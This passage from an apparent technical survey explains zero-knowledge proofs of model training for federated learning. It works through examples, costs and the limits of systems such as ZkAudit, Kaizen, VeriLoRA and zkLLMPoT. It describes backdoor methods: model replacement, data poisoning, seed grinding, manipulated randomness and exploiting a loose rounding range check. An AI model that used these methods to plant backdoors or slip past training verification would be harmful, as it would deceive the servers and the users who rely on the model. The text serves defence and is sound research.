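Undetectable backdoors limit how much better bounds can help. As the previous section explained, if a training algorithm allows a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified region, an efficient and sound method must reject nearly all clean models, since it would otherwise expose the backdoored ones. This holds even if every clean model is perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that it applies to any robust training algorithm that has such a backdoor, including future ones.

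If an efficient method often certifies clean models at some distance, a backdoor that is supposed to work within that distance of every input cannot be undetectable. A certificate for even one image would show that the model has no such backdoor.

This does not contradict the backdoor for random Fourier features, whose triggers can be much larger than the distances certified so far. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the trigger might change about ten entries by roughly 3 each, ignoring constant factors. A certificate with ε = 0.015 would not cover such a change, so a model could have both the certificate and the backdoor.

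## Proving how the model was trained

Backdoor tests and robustness certificates both examine the finished weights, and a well-hidden backdoor can pass either. A proof of training shows how the weights were produced, so a client cannot submit weights it edited by hand, even if they look normal.

### The statement

As stated earlier, the client proves that

w = Train(w₀, d, s),

where Train is the server's procedure, w₀ is the shared model, and w, d and s are the client's committed weights, data and random choices. Garg, Goel and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They point out that the commitments remain useful afterwards, because the server can ask for further proofs about the same data or the same model.

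Their soundness definition assumes that the trainer committed to its data honestly. A malicious client might not do this, so the server needs knowledge soundness, as it does for backdoor tests. *ZKBoost* (2026) requires knowledge soundness in its proofs for models built from decision trees, which means the client must know a dataset from which the training procedure produces the model.

### One gradient step in a circuit

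Training consists of many small steps. In step t, the client computes the gradient g of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples, and sets

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg,

where η is the learning rate. The witness contains both sets of weights, the batch and all the intermediate results. The circuit checks that the weights match their commitments, that the batch consists of the committed examples that s selects, and that the equation holds.

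Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts wx for an input x. Let w = 1, and let the batch contain one example with x = 2 and the correct answer 3. The model predicts 2, so its error is −1. For a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or −2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2.

For a deep network, the circuit has to contain the forward pass, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the weight update. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) observe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that the backward pass mostly uses the same kinds of operation as the forward pass. Their system, ZkAudit, proves training and then answers questions about the data.

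Rounding needs more care than it does when running a model. Suppose the circuit stores weights in units of 0.01, and a step should change a weight by 67/100 of a unit. Rounding down gives 0, so the weight never moves, however often this happens. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest unit instead. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the client supplies b and r, and the circuit checks that

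2a + c = 2cb + r and 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 67 and c = 100, the left side is 234, so b = 1 and r = 34. One small image network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.4% of images with this rule, compared with 59.1% with rounding down.

As printed, the range check tests only that 2c − r is not negative, which also allows r = 2c. If a = 50, the client can then choose between b = 1 with r = 0 and b = 0 with r = 200. Each such choice has a tiny effect, but a training run contains a huge number of roundings, and an attacker could choose which way every tie is rounded. Checking that 2c − r − 1 is not negative removes the choice.

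The client must do the training itself in this whole-number arithmetic, because weights from ordinary GPU training would differ slightly and fail the check. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. The client submits exactly the weights that the circuit computed, which avoids the rounding mismatch that affects backdoor tests.

### Joining the steps

Each step's proof refers to two commitments, to the weights before and after the step. If the client publishes a proof for every step, the server checks that each step starts from the commitment where the previous one ended, and that the first step starts from w₀. The final commitment must be of a kind that the server can add up, or the client must link it to a commitment of that kind, as the section on secure aggregation explains.

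Many training methods also carry information from one step to the next. Momentum, for example, updates the weights using a running average m of past gradients. If the commitments covered only the weights, a client could replace m between steps. In the one-weight example, setting m to −20 would move the weight from 1 to 3 in a single step that looks valid. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore commits to these averages as well as the weights, and ties each step to its learning rate and batch.

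The client can merge the proofs so that the server has only one to check. The client builds a circuit that verifies two step proofs and checks that the first ends where the second begins, then proves that it ran this circuit successfully. Eight step proofs become four, then two, then one. Each merge in this technique, called recursion, adds to the client's work.

The chance of a successful forgery grows with the number of training steps, since one false step is enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run of millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security, which would still leave a 128-bit system with about 100 bits.

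### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues built a protocol for logistic regression, which predicts from one weighted sum of the inputs. It combines the imaginary parties used in Nguyen and Thai's proof with techniques from zk-SNARKs. Training on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each took about a second. The proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time. Nearly an hour of this was spent checking the data, and the prover can reuse those checks for another model.

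*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Kaizen proves each gradient step with sumchecks and merges the result into the proof of all earlier steps. The proof stays at about 1.4 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasts. Proving one step on a batch of 16 images originally took 22 minutes. Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. At that speed, a client that takes 100 steps per round would need just over a day to prove each round.

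ZkAudit took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove one training step on a single image, depending on the precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that proving a whole fine-tuning run costs at least $282 if the model must come within 1% of ordinary accuracy. At the rental price they used, $282 pays for about nine days on one machine.

A client can prove the training of larger models if it trains only small add-on matrices. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA proves one such training step for a language model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. At that rate, a hundred steps would take about seven hours.

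For much larger training runs, they propose that the trainer commit to its intermediate results at every step and prove only the steps that an auditor picks. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Sampling makes sense for an auditor checking how much computing power a company used, since a large lie would involve many false steps. It offers much less protection against backdoors, because an attacker needs only one false step to insert new weights. If the server checks five of 100 steps, it has a 5% chance of catching this attacker.

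Trusted hardware is again far faster than cryptography. *VerifiableFL* (2024) has the hardware sign evidence for each transformation of the data during federated training and reports less than 10% overhead.

### A proof for every federated round

The systems above have a single trainer. In federated learning, a server combines the clients' updates into the shared model, so proofs from the clients alone don't stop the server from altering the result. In Falafel, by Bontekoe and colleagues, each client proves its local training steps, and the server proves that it updated the shared weights correctly. An outsider can then check the whole process, from the datasets to the final model, without seeing any client's data or intermediate weights.

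For LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, proving one round took roughly 150 seconds and produced a 70 kB proof. The proving time is similar to that of earlier systems, but the proofs are 10 to 15 times smaller. At that rate, 100 rounds would take a little over four hours and produce 7 MB of proofs. That seems tolerable over a whole training run, but LeNet is tiny by current standards, and the Kaizen and VeriLoRA figures are a rough guide to what larger models would take.

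The trusted auditor mentioned earlier checks what cryptography can't. It could visit a hospital and confirm that the scans come from real patients, but it would find it much harder to notice that 50 of 10,000 scans have the wrong diagnosis attached.

### zkLLMPoT does not prove training

The circuit in zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, only computes the finished model's score on the auditor's sequences. It contains no gradients, weight updates or training data, so it does not prove how the model was trained, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Liang and colleagues themselves distinguish their system from a proof of the training process, and explain that proving every training step would take too long for a language model.

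A client that edited its weights by hand can therefore get a valid proof as easily as one that trained them. The system can also show that a model scores better than an earlier version, which is some evidence of training. For instance, fine-tuning on biomedical text can lower the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. But an attacker could fine-tune the model honestly and then add the backdoor. The result belongs with the backdoor tests because it proves that a model passed one.

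This explains why zkLLMPoT is so much faster than Kaizen. A proof for one 512-token sequence takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and under a minute for models about a tenth of that size, while Kaizen needs far longer for one step on a much smaller model. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of benchmarks for the separate operations, which were run on artificial numbers and partly interpolated. They leave out the commitment to the weights, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. A federated client would have to repeat this commitment in every round, so the first test in each round would take about four minutes with a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

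### What a training proof rules out

A genuine proof of training would stop the white-pixel backdoor that passed Nguyen and Thai's pruning test, because the attacker set a neuron's weights directly. It would also stop attackers who hide a backdoor under random noise in the last layers or convert a network so that its gradients are zero. None of these attackers could prove that the prescribed steps led from the shared model to the submitted weights.

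Model replacement fails for the same reason. In the one-weight example, honest training moves the weight from 1 to 1.2. An attacker who multiplies this change by ten submits 3, and no valid witness connects 3 to the committed training example.

This would force attackers back to poisoning their data, which was much less effective than model replacement in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

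However, a training proof does not limit the size of an update. Suppose the attacker commits to the same input, x = 2, but with 12 as the correct answer instead of 3. The error is then −10 and the gradient −20, so one honest step moves the weight from 1 to 3, and the attacker gets its scaled update while following the rules. In a model with one weight, the attacker can produce any result it wants by choosing the right false answer. It has less control over a large network, because the same examples have to produce the right change in every weight at once.

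The circuit should therefore also check that inputs and labels lie in their permitted ranges, and the server should keep its norm limit. If the server weights clients in the average by their number of examples, a client could also commit to 100 copies of each example and count 100 times as much.

### Poisoned data and a valid proof

A client that labels images of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and then trains as prescribed produces a backdoored model and a valid proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as one of the two main limitations of ZkAudit.

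With ZkAudit, though, the server can also ask about the data. After the client proves how it trained the model, the server can choose any function of the data and weights, and the client returns the result with a proof that it is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrate this with a check that no training image resembles a copyrighted one, and with statistics on the groups of people represented in the data. On 1,020 pictures of flowers, each kind of audit cost $108.

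A server could adapt these audits to look for poisoning:

| Audit of the committed data | What it can show | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a given picture | no training image looks like a known trigger | a trigger the server doesn't know |
| Share of each label | the labels occur in plausible proportions | pairs of pictures with swapped labels |
| Comparison with a trusted model's labels | few labels look wrong | a small number of false labels |
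| Signatures from approved cameras | the pictures are real photographs | real photographs with false labels |

The first audit would be useful only after an attack, once the server knows what the trigger looks like. The third comes closest to a general check for poisoning, but it would also flag a hospital whose patients have a disease that the trusted model gets wrong. Statistics about the whole dataset are an even weaker check. Luck and colleagues' forged training data, described earlier, got past simple comparisons of this kind.

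ZkAudit also supports counterfactual audits, in which the client trains twice, once with some of the inputs changed, and proves how the results differ. A server could ask for a second run without a suspicious group of examples and compare the two models on triggered inputs. But the server would again need to know the trigger, and the client would have to prove two training runs. For a small film-recommendation model, this cost $8,456.

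Data audits raise the same privacy problem as test data chosen by the server. In a similarity audit, the server could submit a patient's scan and learn whether that patient is in the hospital's data. The clients would need to agree in advance on which questions the server may ask.

### Who chooses the random numbers

An attacker can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still plant a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers (see the section on undetectable backdoors). The attacker could then truthfully prove the training equation for its own choice of s.

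Those attacks tamper with random weights fixed at the start, and in federated learning the server supplies these weights. A client's training still involves random choices, and even the order of the examples affects the result. For example, the one-weight model might start at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and train on two examples with x = 1, one with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0. Training on the 1 first moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while training on the 0 first leaves the weight at 0 and then moves it to 0.5.

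ZkAudit takes the order from a public source of random numbers after the trainer has committed to its data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also offer a version that instead derives the order from a hash of the commitments. This version has the weakness described earlier for trigger searches, since the trainer can keep changing its commitment until the hash gives an order that favours its backdoor. The trainer has to prove only the final training run, so each earlier attempt requires training but no proof.

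Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to keep a trainer from choosing its own random numbers. In the first, the verifier supplies them. Garg and colleagues note that their protocol can adapt to this directly. In federated learning, the server could send each client a random seed after the client commits to its data. This works well for setting the order of the training examples, but fails if clients add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, because a server that chose the noise could subtract it.

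In the second, the client proves that it sampled its random numbers correctly. For example, the client could commit to a secret number u. The server then announces a random number v, and the circuit derives all the random choices from a hash of u and v. The client can't predict v when it picks u, and the server never learns u, so the privacy noise stays secret.

The third is to have several parties generate the numbers jointly, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. Suppose three parties choose 3, 8 and 6, add them to get 17, and keep the last digit, 7. If they announced their numbers in turn, the last party could choose its number to get the result it wanted, so all three must commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. This method suits random numbers that everybody has to trust, such as the starting weights of the shared model.

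Goldwasser and colleagues have two objections to relying on verified training. The smaller one is that proving takes considerably more work than training, as the figures above show. The more serious one is that verified training only covers standardised training, where the trainer contributes nothing but computing power. A customer who hires a company for its expertise cannot specify the training procedure in advance.

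This objection applies to federated learning too, because in practice clients make decisions even though the server prescribes the procedure. A hospital that tries five learning rates and keeps the best result has not followed a procedure with one fixed rate. The server could include the search in the procedure, but the hospital would then have to prove five training runs instead of one. The server can't prescribe the hospital's diagnoses this way, because it would have to know the correct ones already.
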